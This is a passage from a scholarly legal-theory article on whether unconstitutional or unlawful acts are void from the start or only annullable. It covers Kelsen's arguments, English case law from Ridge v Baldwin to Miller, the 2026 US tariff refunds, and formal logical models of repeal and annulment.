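Kelsen also found support in American law. He counted Chief Justice Hughes, who wrote the *Chicot County* opinion, among the lawyers who rejected the void ab initio doctrine. He thought a Massachusetts court had put the point best in 1834, when it suggested that a formal act of legislation is better called voidable than void.

### Can a court judge something that is not law?

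The fourth step is the easiest to attack. A court can find that two people never concluded a contract, or that a supposed will is a forgery, without first treating the contract or the will as valid, because it is judging an event or a document. A court that reviews a statute can likewise examine the text and the parliamentary vote, which exist whether or not they produced a law.

In 1928, Kelsen distinguished between the subjective meaning of an act, which is what it is presented as, and what it objectively is under the law. An act is null if it is presented as a legal act but objectively is not one. A court can therefore examine whether an act is a legal act without accepting that it is.

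The 1960 edition of the *Pure Theory of Law*, which Bonavides quotes, has a sharper version of the argument. A statute can be valid only on the basis of the constitution, so Kelsen considered it a contradiction to call a valid statute unconstitutional. An invalid statute cannot be unconstitutional either, because it does not legally exist and so no legal statement can be made about it. Kelsen concluded that "unconstitutional" can only mean that the constitution provides a special procedure for removing the statute.

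The claim about invalid statutes goes too far. "This text never became law" is a legal statement, and it can decide a case. The bondholder in *Norton* lost because of it. Kelsen's conclusion also needs to account for the question judges face before they rule, which is whether the statute conflicts with the constitution. They cannot find the answer in a ruling they have not yet given.

Kelsen answered the second problem in the 1934 edition, where he described unconstitutionality as a condition, laid down in the constitution, for starting a procedure that can end in annulment. Judges can then look for that condition. But this means that the ruling has two parts. The court finds a defect that was already there and then changes the law because of it, and only the change is constitutive.

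### What Kelsen allowed in 1928

Kelsen is more cautious in the 1928 essay than in the 1942 article. He defines a null act as one that lacks legal character from the beginning, so no act is needed to remove it and anyone may disregard it. He says that no legal order can treat everything presented as an official act as valid until someone annuls it. If a person with no public authority at all issues a decree, it would be pointless to require a procedure to annul it. Kelsen extends this to legislation, where he says there are "without a doubt" acts that only look like statutes. He considers the possibility that such acts are null a kind of protection for the constitution.

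Kelsen accepted that some acts are null without annulment, but he held that nobody can take an act's nullity for granted before an authority decides the matter. If someone refuses to obey and the authority has to decide, it may find the act valid. If it finds the act null, Kelsen treats the decision as an annulment that takes effect from the day of the act. A constitution might try to avoid this by setting a minimum condition, for example that whatever appears as a statute in the official gazette counts as one, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular text met the condition.

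In 1942, Kelsen wrote that an act that presents itself as a legal act cannot be characterized as null from the start. As worded, this conflicts with the 1928 text, where sham statutes present themselves as legal acts but are still null. The two texts can be reconciled by reading the later one as describing only how things look to the deciding authority, but Kelsen did not restrict it in that way.

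Kelsen's earlier version, in the 1928 essay, is more plausible. There he argues that everyone originally has the power to treat a defective act as null, and that acts become merely annullable only where the legal order takes this power away and reserves it to particular bodies. He thereby concedes that whether an unconstitutional statute is void or annullable depends on the constitution in question.

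The Austrian Constitution took the power away and reserved it to a single court. The U.S. Constitution contains no comparable rule, and Kelsen admitted that without a clear provision one can answer such questions in contradictory ways. A defender of *Norton* could therefore accept the whole 1928 argument and reply that American law never took the power away.

A legal system without any nullity would also be unworkable, because an annulling judgment is itself a purported legal act. If impostors issue one, officials must be able to ignore it without waiting for another judgment, which might also come from impostors.

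### Void, or only known to be void

The point about competence is harder to answer. The obvious objection is that Kelsen confuses being void with being known to be void. A patient is dead before the doctor arrives, even if only a doctor may certify the death. In the same way, a statute could be void from the day it was passed, even if only a court may establish this with authority.

Kelsen can reply that legal validity, unlike death, is not a natural fact. Whether a statute is valid depends on what people and officials are legally bound to do. If they all have to follow it until the court rules, calling it "really" void changes no one's duties. The florist may be convinced that the fee law is void, but Kelsen writes that "only the opinion of the court is decisive".

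This reply works only if a rule's validity and the duty to apply it are the same thing, as Kelsen consistently treats them. When an American judge refuses to apply a statute in one case, Carpentier would say that the statute is valid but inapplicable, while Kelsen says that the judge has annulled it for that case. Kelsen argued similarly in 1928 that a repealed law keeps a remnant of validity if courts still apply it to earlier facts, and that a constitutional court can remove this remnant by ruling that the law "was unconstitutional".

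Someone who separates the two ideas can reply, as in A.'s case, that the statute was not law but officials still had to apply it. Juan José Moreno, whom Bonavides counts among Kelsen's followers, similarly treats the court's ruling as declaratory on whether the norm is valid and constitutive on whether it is in force.

Moreno's position does not lead to anarchy, because nobody may disregard the statute before the court rules. It also shows that the argument from competence proves less than Kelsen wanted. If only a court may set a statute aside, the statute is binding until a court does so, but it may still have failed to meet the constitution's conditions for becoming law.

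The choice between the two accounts matters most when a constitution does not specify when a ruling takes effect. If the statute was never valid, the court should normally undo its past effects and needs a reason to leave any of them in place. On Kelsen's account, the statute was valid until the ruling, so its past effects normally stand and the court needs authority to undo them. The florist could owe nothing on either account, but on Kelsen's the court would need a rule allowing it to annul the statute from year 1.

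### Relief from a law and punishment under one

Kelsen also used the American Constitution to argue against the void ab initio doctrine. The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which attach penalties to conduct after the event. Kelsen reasoned that a court that annuls a statute retroactively performs a legislative act with retroactive force, and that such an act is hardly compatible with the ban. He acknowledged that this interpretation was not generally accepted.

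The argument is circular, because only someone who already regards the ruling as legislation will see a new law in it. On the traditional view, the court merely finds that there was never a law.

The ban is also narrower than Kelsen's argument requires. Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the U.S. Supreme Court has confined it to penal laws that leave the accused worse off. A court that orders the baker's fee refunded or frees a prisoner puts nobody at risk of punishment. Refunds can be expensive and may be unfair to people who relied on the statute, but neither problem involves retroactive punishment.

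Kelsen's worry is justified in one kind of case. Suppose an old act made it a crime to sell certain radio sets, and a later act made the sale legal. A trader sells some sets, and a court then annuls the later act from the start. If this means the old act was in force all along, the trader is guilty of a crime for something the published law allowed. The void ab initio doctrine leads to the same result unless the court makes an exception. This is a good reason not to let an annulment create criminal liability for the past, but it is not an argument against retroactive relief.

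### When the competent court cannot rule

Austria soon faced a severe test of the idea that a law stands until the competent court annuls it. According to Hinghofer-Szalkay, during the coup of 1933 and 1934 the federal government tried to keep up the appearance of legality while issuing ordinances that were "manifestly unconstitutional but not null". Vienna, which had a Social Democratic majority, could have challenged them in the Constitutional Court, but the government disabled the court first. No other court could annul the ordinances, so they remained in force.

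Kelsen's theory describes this situation accurately, which is uncomfortable for its defenders. He argued that reserving the power to certain bodies was necessary to avoid anarchy, but this assumes that those bodies can act. When they cannot, an openly unconstitutional rule binds officials as firmly as any other. Under diffuse review, every Austrian judge would at least have had a legal ground for refusing to apply the ordinances, although it is hard to know how many would have used it.

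In his 1928 essay, Kelsen allowed a narrow exception for acts that merely look like law and need no annulment. But he said that legal theory has no general formula for telling such acts from defective but valid ones, and that legal systems usually leave the question to the competent authority. In 1933, that authority was the Court, which the government had disabled.

Austria returned to centralised review after 1945. According to Hinghofer-Szalkay, the prevailing opinion among Austrian lawyers is now that no rule ranking below the provisions that establish the Court can stop it from functioning. That comes close to saying that a rule meant to do so would be void without annulment.

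## Void and voidable acts

On Kelsen's account, nearly every defective legal act is *voidable*, meaning it has effect until a competent body sets it aside. A *void* act has no effect from the beginning, so nobody needs to set it aside. Void and voidable describe whether an act needs setting aside, while ex tunc and ex nunc describe how far back the setting aside reaches. Contreras (2024), in *Validity and Invalidation*, points out that a court dealing with a defective act may give its ruling partly retroactive effect or confine it to the future.

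### A widow's second wedding

Suppose a widow receives a pension of 1,000 a month that stops for good if she remarries. She goes through a wedding on 1 January of year 1, and the pension stops. A court rules on the marriage on 1 January of year 3.

In English law, a marriage is void if the husband already had a wife, but only voidable if the couple never consummated it. Until 1971, the annulment of a voidable marriage took effect from the wedding day. Under what is now section 16 of the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973, it takes effect only from the court's order, and the marriage counts as having existed until then. Divorce also takes effect from the order, but it ends a marriage that had no defect.

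| | Does the marriage need a court to end it? | How far back does the ending reach? | Pension owed for years 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void marriage | No | There was never a marriage | 24,000 |
| Voidable marriage, annulled ex tunc | Yes | To the wedding day | 24,000 |
| Voidable marriage, annulled ex nunc | Yes | To the court's order | 0 |
| Valid marriage, ended by divorce | Yes | To the court's order | 0 |

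The void marriage and the one annulled ex tunc lead to the same payment, but only because somebody went to court in time to annul the voidable one. If the widow dies during year 2, her heirs can still prove that a void marriage was void and claim the missing pension. Nobody can annul a voidable marriage after a spouse has died, so it remains valid and her heirs cannot claim the pension.

A void act never had any effect, so a court has no past effects to preserve. The table therefore has no row for a void act that ends only from now on. A court can still refuse a remedy for what people did before it ruled, as the Irish Supreme Court did for most of the tax refunds.

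### A dismissal without a hearing

English judges have argued for decades about whether the unlawful acts of public authorities are void or voidable. *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964) is the usual starting point. A jury acquitted Charles Ridge, the chief constable of Brighton, of conspiring to obstruct the course of justice, but the trial judge criticized his conduct. The local police authority then dismissed him without telling him the charges or giving him a proper hearing, and he lost his pension rights. The authority relied on the dismissal and on the Home Secretary's rejection of his appeal, which was final by statute.

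The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by a majority that the dismissal was void and that the Home Secretary's decision could not make it valid. Lord Reid saw no reason to doubt the older cases in which judges had called a decision void when the decision-maker ignored the rules of fair procedure.

Ridge would also have got his declaration if the act had been voidable, but Forsyth gives the standard argument for treating unlawful acts as void in *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts*. A voidable act exists in law for a time, so some legal power must support it then. But an official who acts unlawfully acts outside the powers that Parliament granted (*ultra vires*), and no statute gives officials a general power to make decisions "however wrong or gross". Kelsen would answer that the power comes from the rule reserving review to the courts, but that rule is disputed in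 England.

### A price order and a cigarette

In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1975), the government had capped the prices of the company's tranquillizers by order. The company argued that the order was void because the Monopolies Commission had prepared the underlying report unfairly. The government sought an injunction to enforce the caps until a trial could settle the point. Someone who obtains such an injunction must usually promise to compensate the other side if the claim later fails. The House of Lords held that the government, which was enforcing the law, did not have to make this promise.

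Lord Reid described the order as law unless and until a court found it ultra vires. Lord Diplock added that, after such a finding, the order would be "incapable of ever having had any legal effect" on the parties' rights. These remarks put the order in the same category as the marriage annulled ex tunc, although Lord Diplock thought that the contract-law terms "void" and "voidable" only caused confusion here. The retroactive effect would also have helped the company little for the period before trial. If it had won, the caps would never have bound it, but it would already have sold its drugs at the capped prices with no promise of compensation.

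Peter Boddington took the argument further in the House of Lords in *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998). He had smoked on a train to Brighton in 1994, although the rail company had put no-smoking signs in every carriage, and a magistrate fined him £10 under a railway byelaw. Boddington argued that a power to "regulate" smoking on trains did not include a power to ban it altogether. The prosecution relied on the signs, and the court below held that only a court conducting judicial review could decide whether they were lawful.

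The House of Lords unanimously rejected that view. A defendant may argue in any criminal court that the rule is invalid, and someone who breaks an invalid byelaw commits no crime. Boddington still had to pay, because the Lords also found the ban lawful.

The ruling matters because magistrates have no power to quash a byelaw. If a byelaw were valid until quashed, magistrates would have to convict people under a rule they knew to be unlawful. In *Bugg* (1993), the court had accepted this result for byelaws with procedural defects. The House of Lords disapproved of that decision, and Lord Irvine gave the example of a person convicted the day before another court quashes the byelaw. Quashing the byelaw retroactively could in principle clear that person's name, but only if somebody with the money and legal standing brought the case to quash it.

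All five judges held that a defendant need not have the byelaw set aside first, but they agreed much less about what effect an unlawful byelaw had before the ruling, and they left that question open. Lord Irvine said that once a court has ruled a byelaw unlawful, it counts as "never having had any legal effect at all". Lord Browne-Wilkinson refused to go that far, because people arrange their lives around a byelaw they take to be valid, and a later ruling "cannot rewrite history". Lord Slynn thought that undoing what people had done might cause worse trouble than the invalidity.

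### Wade: void for whom?

The English administrative lawyer H. W. R. Wade explained the apparent contradiction by treating nullity as relative. A court treats an act as void only if the right person seeks the right remedy in time. Otherwise the act has the same effect as a valid one. Wade and Forsyth's textbook, which Lord Slynn quoted in *Boddington*, describes the word "void" as "meaningless in any absolute sense".

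Two older cases show how a challenge can fail without any finding that the act was lawful. In *Smith v East Elloe* (1956), a landowner alleged that a council had obtained a compulsory purchase order in bad faith, but she sued after the six-week time limit, so the order stood. Lord Radcliffe said that even an order made in bad faith "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". In *Durayappah v Fernando* (1967), a minister in Ceylon had dissolved a city council without giving it a hearing. The mayor sued and lost because only the council could complain.

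A void act differs from a voidable one when a public authority has to go to court itself, although Wade's description fits a voidable act almost perfectly and Kelsen could have accepted most of it. In *Wandsworth v Winder* (1985), a council tenant refused to pay a rent increase, waited for the council to sue, and then argued that the increase was unlawful. The House of Lords allowed the defence, although Winder had not brought a separate challenge to the increase. The florist who withholds the stall fee is in Winder's position, whereas the baker, who has paid, needs a remedy and has to meet its deadline. This partly explains the Irish tax cases, in which nullity mainly protected people who had kept their money.

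### An order that binds even if it is null

A court's own order is different. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (Majera) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a bail order was defective. Majera, a Rwandan man whom the government wanted to deport, applied for bail in July 2015. The order had to require him, by statute, to appear before an immigration officer, but the judge told him to report to his probation supervisor instead. The judge also declined to forbid unpaid work, because Majera wanted to keep volunteering in a charity shop. Later that day, the Home Secretary's department released him but forbade unpaid work anyway.

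Majera relied on the bail order. The Home Secretary eventually argued that it was void and that she could therefore impose her own conditions. The Court of Appeal agreed, which implied that Majera had been unlawfully at large for more than three years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that even if the order was invalid, the Home Secretary had to comply with it until a court varied it or set it aside. Lord Reed traced this rule to an 1846 case and accepted that it sounds paradoxical, because it covers "null" orders as well as irregular ones.

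In one of the cases he reviewed, a hospital detained a patient again after a mental health tribunal had ordered the patient's discharge. The Court of Appeal agreed with a lower court's decision to quash the tribunal's order as unlawful, but also held that the hospital had acted unlawfully by defying the order while it stood. In another, the court upheld convictions for breaching a non-molestation order that a judge had since set aside for a procedural irregularity. The duty to obey a court order therefore still applies to the period before it was set aside. Breaking a defective court order may well be an offence, unlike breaking a void byelaw.

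Lord Reed gave two reasons for this difference. First, litigants and officials must not decide for themselves whether a court order is binding. Second, the Home Secretary had been a party to the bail hearing and could have asked the court to correct its mistake, whereas a passenger may first encounter a byelaw when the police bring a charge. Both reasons are strong when applied to a government department, but the second is much weaker when applied to someone whom a court has bound without a hearing. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, American law also treats mistaken court decrees as binding when issued, but generally does not treat unlawful agency regulations that way.

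Lord Reed also went beyond court orders, calling it an over-simplification to say that an unlawful regulation never had any legal effect. He wrote that nobody can describe an unlawful act as void before a court intervenes. This view is close to Kelsen's, but it is hard to apply to a smoker with a good defence, who commits no crime by smoking on the train, months before any magistrate hears the case. Lord Reed's caution has more support in practice on how far a ruling reaches, and a 2022 statute has since let courts delay a quashing order or limit its retroactive effect.

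Other official decisions do lose their effect from the start. In *R (N3) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that people who had won appeals against orders removing their British citizenship had been citizens throughout. This decided the nationality of a child born between her father's order and his successful appeal, since she could be British only if he was British when she was born.

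### Forsyth's second actor

Forsyth considers unlawful acts "theoretically void yet functionally voidable". A common response, which Lord Diplock adopted, is to presume that an act is valid until a court rules otherwise. Forsyth objects that this presumption lets courts punish people under unlawful rules and makes everyone who cannot afford a lawsuit obey whatever an official decides.

Forsyth's alternative starts from the observation that a void act still exists in fact, for example as a document or a sign on a wall, and that other people act on it. He calls such a person the *second actor*. Whether the second actor's act is valid depends on that actor's own legal powers, which may require the first act to be valid or only to exist.

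Two criminal cases show the difference. In *Wicks* (1998), a planning authority served a notice requiring a man to reduce the height of a building, and he was prosecuted for not complying. He claimed that the authority had acted in bad faith. The House of Lords held that, under the planning statute, a court could convict if the notice was formally in order and had not been quashed. In *Head* (1959), a man was charged with having sex with a woman under care in a mental institution. The offence required her to be there lawfully, but the orders placing her there were defective, so the conviction was quashed. The first act was open to challenge in both cases, but the convicting court needed it to be valid only in *Head*.

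Statutes occasionally settle the matter expressly. Under the Marriage Act 1949, certain weddings are valid even if the building was never properly certified as a place of worship, but a marriage is void if the couple knowingly marry on an expired certificate. The same person can also make an invalid decision and then act on it. A prison governor calculated a woman's release date in good faith, using the courts' interpretation of the law at the time, and held her until that date. The courts later corrected their interpretation, which meant that he had held her 59 days too long. She recovered damages, so the governor's power to hold her must have depended on a correct calculation.

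South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal adopted the theory in *Oudekraal* (2004). Decades earlier, an official had approved a housing development on a mountainside near Cape Town without taking account of Muslim graves on the land. The court held that the approval was unlawful, but that the city could not ignore it and had to ask a court to set it aside. The court also refused to declare that the owner could build, because that would have put the court's authority behind an unlawful act.

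Critics took the theory to mean that anyone who reasonably relies on an unlawful act is protected. Forsyth replied that *Head* shows otherwise. A more serious difficulty is that most statutes don't specify the second actor's powers. Forsyth suggests that courts should be more willing to uphold the later act if Parliament meant people to rely on the first one and undoing what followed would cause substantial injustice, and less willing if the later act infringes someone's human rights. These are sensible guides, but they bring back much of the weighing of consequences that the theory was supposed to replace. The theory's advantage is that a court has to weigh those consequences for a particular power, instead of declaring an act valid or void for every purpose.

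In A.'s case in Ireland, the prison governor was a second actor whose authority came from the court's sentence, so the governor did nothing wrong by holding A. in 2005, even if the offence had already lapsed. The convicting court was also a second actor, but *Head* suggests that its conviction could not stand without a valid offence.

### A blank sheet of paper

The UK Supreme Court applied the idea of nullity most literally in *R (Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019). In August 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament, which means ending its session and stopping both Houses from sitting. The prorogation was to last five weeks, from 9 September to 14 October, shortly before the date set for Brexit. The eleven judges held that the advice was unlawful because it frustrated Parliament's work without justification.

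Royal commissioners had relied on the resulting order when they came to Parliament and read out the prorogation. The court's key paragraph, printed in The Independent, described the order as "unlawful, void and of no effect" and said that it should be quashed. It was as if, the court said, the commissioners had walked in "with a blank sheet of paper". Parliament was therefore still in session and met again the next day.

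The court could have ended the prorogation only from 24 September, the day of its judgment. But the prorogation had also ended the parliamentary session, and bills still in progress had fallen with it. Treating the order as void from the start revived those bills without anyone having to reintroduce them. It also undid the Queen's assent to a bill on repairing the Parliament buildings, which nobody had challenged but which the commissioners had announced at the prorogation ceremony. The Speaker told the Commons that the assent would have to be given again. On Forsyth's theory, one would first ask whether the power to announce the assent depended on the prorogation order at all, but repeating the short ceremony was much easier than arguing about that.

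The court changed the legal status of the two weeks in which members of Parliament had not sat from a prorogation to something more like an adjournment. But no ruling could restore that time, and the questions that members would have put to ministers in September went unasked.

### Refunding the emergency tariffs

The United States now faces the same problem on a far larger scale. On 20 February, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The government had already collected about $166 billion under that act. The Court did not address refunds, as Bloomberg Government's *Act Fast for Tariff Refunds as Trump Walks Back DOJ Assurances* (2026) noted.

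If the tariffs never had a legal basis, every importer paid money that was not owed. Getting it back depends on how far customs officials have processed the import. They *liquidate* an import when they fix the final duty on it, and the liquidation becomes final once the importer can no longer protest. On 4 March, Judge Richard Eaton of the federal trade court ordered officials to disregard the tariffs for imports that they had not yet liquidated or whose liquidation was not yet final. A further order on 27 March extended the refunds to imports whose liquidation was final, according to Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Clarifies Broad IEEPA Tariff Refund Eligibility* (2026).

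The government resisted that extension. Its refund system accepted only imports that officials had liquidated in the preceding 90 days, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In an order of 15 July, the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) announced that customs would also have to recalculate the duties on certain finally liquidated imports. Importers who had already sued could then claim for these, but it remained unclear whether others could, as Morgan Lewis' *Reliquidation and Relief* (2026) explained.

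Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, reports that the government had refunded more than $115 billion in tariffs by August. The trade court certified a class action on 8 October, and on 10 November the importers' lawyers asked for an order to refund all importers, more than 330,000 of them, automatically. The administration wants to pay only those who sued and has until 9 December to respond.

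The administration's position applies Wade's relative nullity to a tax. The tariffs are void for an importer who brought the right claim and are treated as valid for one who did not. Under Forsyth's theory, the customs officials are second actors, and the question is whether their power to make a liquidation final depended on the duty being lawful. If any liquidation becomes final when nobody protests it in time, the government can keep the money even though the tariffs were void, much as the final judgment protected the Arkansas drainage district. Such deadlines are easiest to defend when an importer knew of the problem and could realistically have objected, which is truer of large companies with trade lawyers than of people who paid a tariff on a single item they bought online.

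Even a complete refund would go to the importer of record. Many importers raised their prices to cover the tariffs, and shoppers who paid those prices depend on those importers to pass any of the money on.

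## A formal account of what each kind of removal changes

When the UK Supreme Court ruled on 24 September 2019 that the prorogation of Parliament had never had legal effect, it changed the legal status of the two weeks that had already passed. A judgment cannot literally change what the law was on 10 September, yet lawyers routinely say that judgments change the law for the past, and they mostly agree on what follows. Logicians have tried to work out what exactly changes. Their most useful answer is that the old version of the law stays as it was, but lawyers now assess the past under a new version.

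### One set of norms for each moment

Much of the formal work on removal starts from a model by two Argentine legal philosophers, Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, which Sebastián Agüero-SanJuan explains in the journal Revus (2023). In their sense, a *legal system* is the set of norms that belong to the law at one moment, plus their logical consequences. A *legal order* is the sequence of those systems. People normally use "French law" or "Austrian law" to mean an order. Whenever someone with the necessary power enacts or repeals a norm, a new system replaces the old one.

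In 1991, Bulygin reduced the model to five rules:

1. The norms of the first constitution form the first system.
2. If a norm in the current system empowers someone to enact another norm, and that person enacts it, the new norm belongs to the next system.
3. If a norm in the current system empowers someone to repeal another norm, and that person repeals it, the repealed norm is missing from the next system.
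4. A norm that nobody has repealed belongs to the next system too.
5. Each system contains the logical consequences of its norms.

When the council repeals the fee law on 1 July of year 2, the systems up to that date still contain the law, the later ones do not, and nothing else has to change.

The main complication is that a repeal may target a logical consequence of other norms. Suppose one norm classes stallholders as traders and another charges every trader 500. Stallholders then owe 500, although nobody enacted a norm in those words. If the council wants to repeal only that consequence, it has to give up either the classification or the charge, because the two together imply it. Alchourrón and Bulygin hold that logic cannot settle which norm to remove. They require only that the repeal remove no more than necessary.

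A judge deciding an old case needs more than the current system, so Bulygin separates the time during which a norm belongs to successive systems from the time during which courts have to apply it. The judge starts with the system on the day of judgment, and its norms about application may refer back to an earlier one. Under a saving clause, for example, the fee law is no longer in the system, but a norm that is in the system requires the judge to apply it. Carpentier, in *Problèmes relatifs à l'identification temporelle des systèmes juridiques*, adds the date of the facts as a variable. Transitional provisions, for example, can extend a repealed rule to facts that occur after the repeal.

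### Why annulment does not fit

An ex tunc annulment would have to remove the fee law from past systems, and the model has no operation for this. In *La derogación y la anulación como modalidades del ámbito temporal de validez* (1996), Ulises Schmill Ordóñez quotes a passage in which Alchourrón and Bulygin call the existence of norms in time a mere metaphor. They argue that a norm that belongs to a set never stops belonging to it and can only be missing from the next set. So the statement that the fee law belonged to the system of 1 March of year 1 stays true, whatever a court decides in year 2.

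A court cannot remove the law from the order as a whole either, because norms belong to the individual sets and not to the sequence, as Rodríguez (2006) points out in *La tensión entre dos concepciones de los sistemas jurídicos*. Enacting or repealing a norm is only a reason to replace one set with another.

Rodríguez discusses a case in which a court avoided the problem. In 2004, the Supreme Court of Argentina had to decide whether it was too late to punish Enrique Arancibia Clavel. A trial court had found that between 1974 and 1978 he belonged to a branch of the Chilean secret police that persecuted exiles in Argentina. The limitation period had already run out when Argentina approved a convention in 1995 under which crimes against humanity never become time-barred. The majority held that the convention only affirmed a rule of customary international law that was already in force when the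 acts took place. Judge Belluscio dissented, arguing that applying the convention would violate the ban on retroactive criminal law.

In terms of the model, the majority found the rule in the systems of the 1970s rather than applying the law of 1995 retroactively. A court that strikes down a statute can do something similar only if it accepts that the statute never entered the system.

Alchourrón and Bulygin did allow for that. On their account, the makers of a constitution reject certain norms in advance, such as norms that infringe basic rights. If parliament enacts one anyway, the courts can declare it unconstitutional, and it does not become part of the system. This is close to the void ab initio doctrine. Schmill objects that nobody can reject a norm that does not yet exist, just as nobody can hunt a hare that has not been born. The objection is weak, because people often exclude things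 in advance. A club can decide today not to admit anyone who applies next year without a reference.

A more serious gap in the account concerns the period between parliament's vote and the court's ruling. If the norm is outside the system from the day of the vote, the court merely reports this, as the defenders of *Norton* say. If it is outside only from the day of the ruling, the ruling works like a repeal, and the systems before that day still contain the norm.

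Another solution uses norms about application. The system after 1 July of year 2 could contain an instruction not to apply the fee law to any facts, including those of year 1. The florist would then owe nothing, although the earlier systems would still have contained the law. This is roughly what Kelsen meant by retroactive annulment. But the instruction is crude, because a court can only apply the law to the facts of year 1 or not apply it. It also does not settle which permits, debts or legal statuses people keep if they acquired them under other rules because the fee law once applied to them.

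### Filling in the end date

Schmill gives a simpler account, in which repeal and annulment do the same thing. A complete norm specifies what people have to do, who has to do it, where and when. Legislatures usually set a statute's start date but leave its end date open, because they don't know how long they will want it. A repeal supplies the end date. In Schmill's view, constitutions usually require the same procedure for repealing a statute as for enacting it because a repeal completes what parliament left incomplete when it enacted the statute.

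An annulment also fills in the end date, but only under certain conditions. Typically, the norm must conflict with a higher one, someone must start the right procedure, and a competent body must rule. Schmill compares this to a clause that ends a contract if some event occurs, or to a foreign investment act that lapses when a free trade treaty enters into force.

The proposal handles ex nunc and pro futuro removal well, since the council or the court can write 1 July of year 2 or 1 January of year 3 in the blank. The proposal also avoids treating repeal as a peculiar kind of norm that regulates no conduct, as Kelsen came to do in his late work.

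Schmill does not work out backdated annulment, but one can try to extend the idea to it. To annul the fee law ex tunc, a court would set the end date to 1 January of year 1, the day the law began, so that its period of validity has no length. That gives the right answer for anyone who asks in year 3 but the wrong one about the spring of year 1, when the period had no end date and so the baker had to pay 500. A record with a single end date cannot show both, so it also needs the date on which somebody entered the end date.

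Schmill thinks the sequence of systems is needlessly complicated. In a country of eighty million people, every purchase of a sweet creates new legal relations, so the systems would succeed one another faster than anyone could follow. This is not a strong objection, since a lawyer using the model only has to compare the two or three systems that matter to a case. But both the sequence and the end date can record only one version of the law for a given past day.

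### Why deleting conclusions removes too much

The two 2008 papers by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo address this limitation and the problem of what happens to everything that followed from the removed rule. They use *defeasible logic*, in which a rule such as A⇒B means "if A, then normally B". A good enough reason against a conclusion can override it. The logic also has *defeaters*, rules that can block a conclusion but never establish one.

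In the first paper, Governatori and Rotolo try to avoid using dates. They start with the theory of belief revision, which Alchourrón founded with Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In that theory, *contraction* removes a statement from a body of beliefs. The obvious way to annul a rule is therefore to contract its conclusion.

Suppose A is a fact and there are two rules, A⇒B and B⇒C. For instance, the baker has opened a stall (A), whoever opens a stall is a registered trader (B), and registered traders may use the market's water tap (C). If a court annuls the registration rule and someone deletes only B from the list of conclusions, C stays on the list with nothing to support it. So the procedure also has to delete everything that follows from B.

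If we add a third rule, A⇒C, under which anyone who opens a stall may use the tap, the procedure still deletes C because C follows from B. But the baker no longer needs B, since opening a stall is now enough. The procedure leaves only A, so annulling one rule has in effect also annulled A⇒C, which nobody challenged.

Working on conclusions also confuses evidence with law, so correcting the evidence in one case can change the law for everyone. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a tax rule under which people with a high income pay the top rate, and a taxpayer, Nino, with a high income. Someone then withdraws the finding about Nino's income by contraction. The list of conclusions still contains "Nino pays the top rate", and when the procedure rebuilds the rules from that list, it produces a rule that everyone pays the top rate, whatever they earn.

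Governatori and Rotolo then try adding an exception, a defeater that blocks B unless a rule other than the registration rule supports it. The baker is no longer a registered trader but may still use the tap under A⇒C. These are the right conclusions for an annulment, but the registration rule remains in the system, so they consider the method better suited to exceptions than to removal.

Deleting the rule itself is cleaner and works for annulment. For repeal it does too much, because the baker may well be entitled to stay registered, and the deletion leaves no support for that. Adding the surviving conclusions back by hand only postpones the difficulty with retroactive changes. Governatori and Rotolo give a counterexample to the natural method for such changes, which is to go back to the earlier system, make the change there and then repeat all later changes in order. Their example starts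 with a system that contains only the fact A. The legislature later adds A⇒B and B⇒C with effect from the start, and later still removes A⇒B, also with effect from the start. No single version of the starting system is then enough to describe what the legislature did.

### Two time lines

In the second paper, Governatori and Rotolo therefore give every rule two dates. One identifies the version of the legal system from which someone is reasoning, and the other fixes when the rule is in force on a time line within that version. The version is written after an "@" sign, so a conclusion at "10@2" holds at time 10 as seen from version 2. A label also marks whether a rule or conclusion lasts until something ends it or holds only at a single moment.

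Their tax example shows why it matters which version of the law applies. A rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone whose taxable income exceeds $100,000 by 31 January. An employee passes that threshold on 4 January. If she files her return on 20 January, her top rate is 50%. The legislature lowers the top rate to 30% on 15 February, so if she files after that, she pays the lower rate on the same income.

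A retroactive change adds a new version whose inner time line differs from the old one, and the old version keeps its own. As the first paper puts it, retroactivity "does not imply that we can really change the past". In the fee example, one can ask whether the law was in force on 1 March of year 1 and get different answers depending on when one asks:

| Fate of the fee law | Asked in year 1 | Asked in year 3 |
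|---|---|---|
| Repealed ex nunc | Yes | Yes |
| Annulled ex tunc | Yes | No |
| Void from the start | No | No |
| Enacted in year 2 with effect from year 1 | No | Yes |

The last row describes laws like the Irish provision of 1980 that charged couples tax for earlier years.

The table also shows where Kelsen and the defenders of *Norton* disagree. They can agree on everything in the right-hand column and differ only about the answer in year 1. In A.'s case, once the Irish court had declared the offence unconstitutional, both sides could say that it did not exist in 2004 as seen from 2006. They would still disagree about whether it existed in 2004 as seen from 2004. The model makes this question precise but does not settle it, because someone must first decide which rules to put into the earlier version.

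Legislatures can be unclear about which row they mean. A French ordinance of 9 August 1944, published in Algiers while the Vichy regime was still issuing laws, declared all the regime's legislation since 16 June 1940 "null and of no effect". It then added that this nullity had to be expressly established, and did so for a list of acts that included the laws on the status of Jews. Carpentier notes that a law that is already null needs no such finding, and wonders whether the finding is really a repeal, perhaps a retroactive one. Many unlisted Vichy laws are still part of French law, which suggests that the "annulled" row fits better, since a void law would not have needed listing.

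### Disabled and deleted rules

Governatori and Rotolo treat changes to the law as *meta-rules*, which are rules whose conclusions are other rules. A meta-rule can alter the content of the rule in its conclusion from a given date in a given version, and repeal and annulment alter that content differently.

A repeal *disables* the rule. The rule remains in the new version, but from the date of the repeal it has no content that could produce a conclusion. The papers write this as ⊥. An annulment *deletes* the rule, so from the date of the annulment the new version no longer contains it. The papers write this as ∅, the sign for the empty set. They call a disabled rule "void", although lawyers would use that word for something closer to a deleted one.

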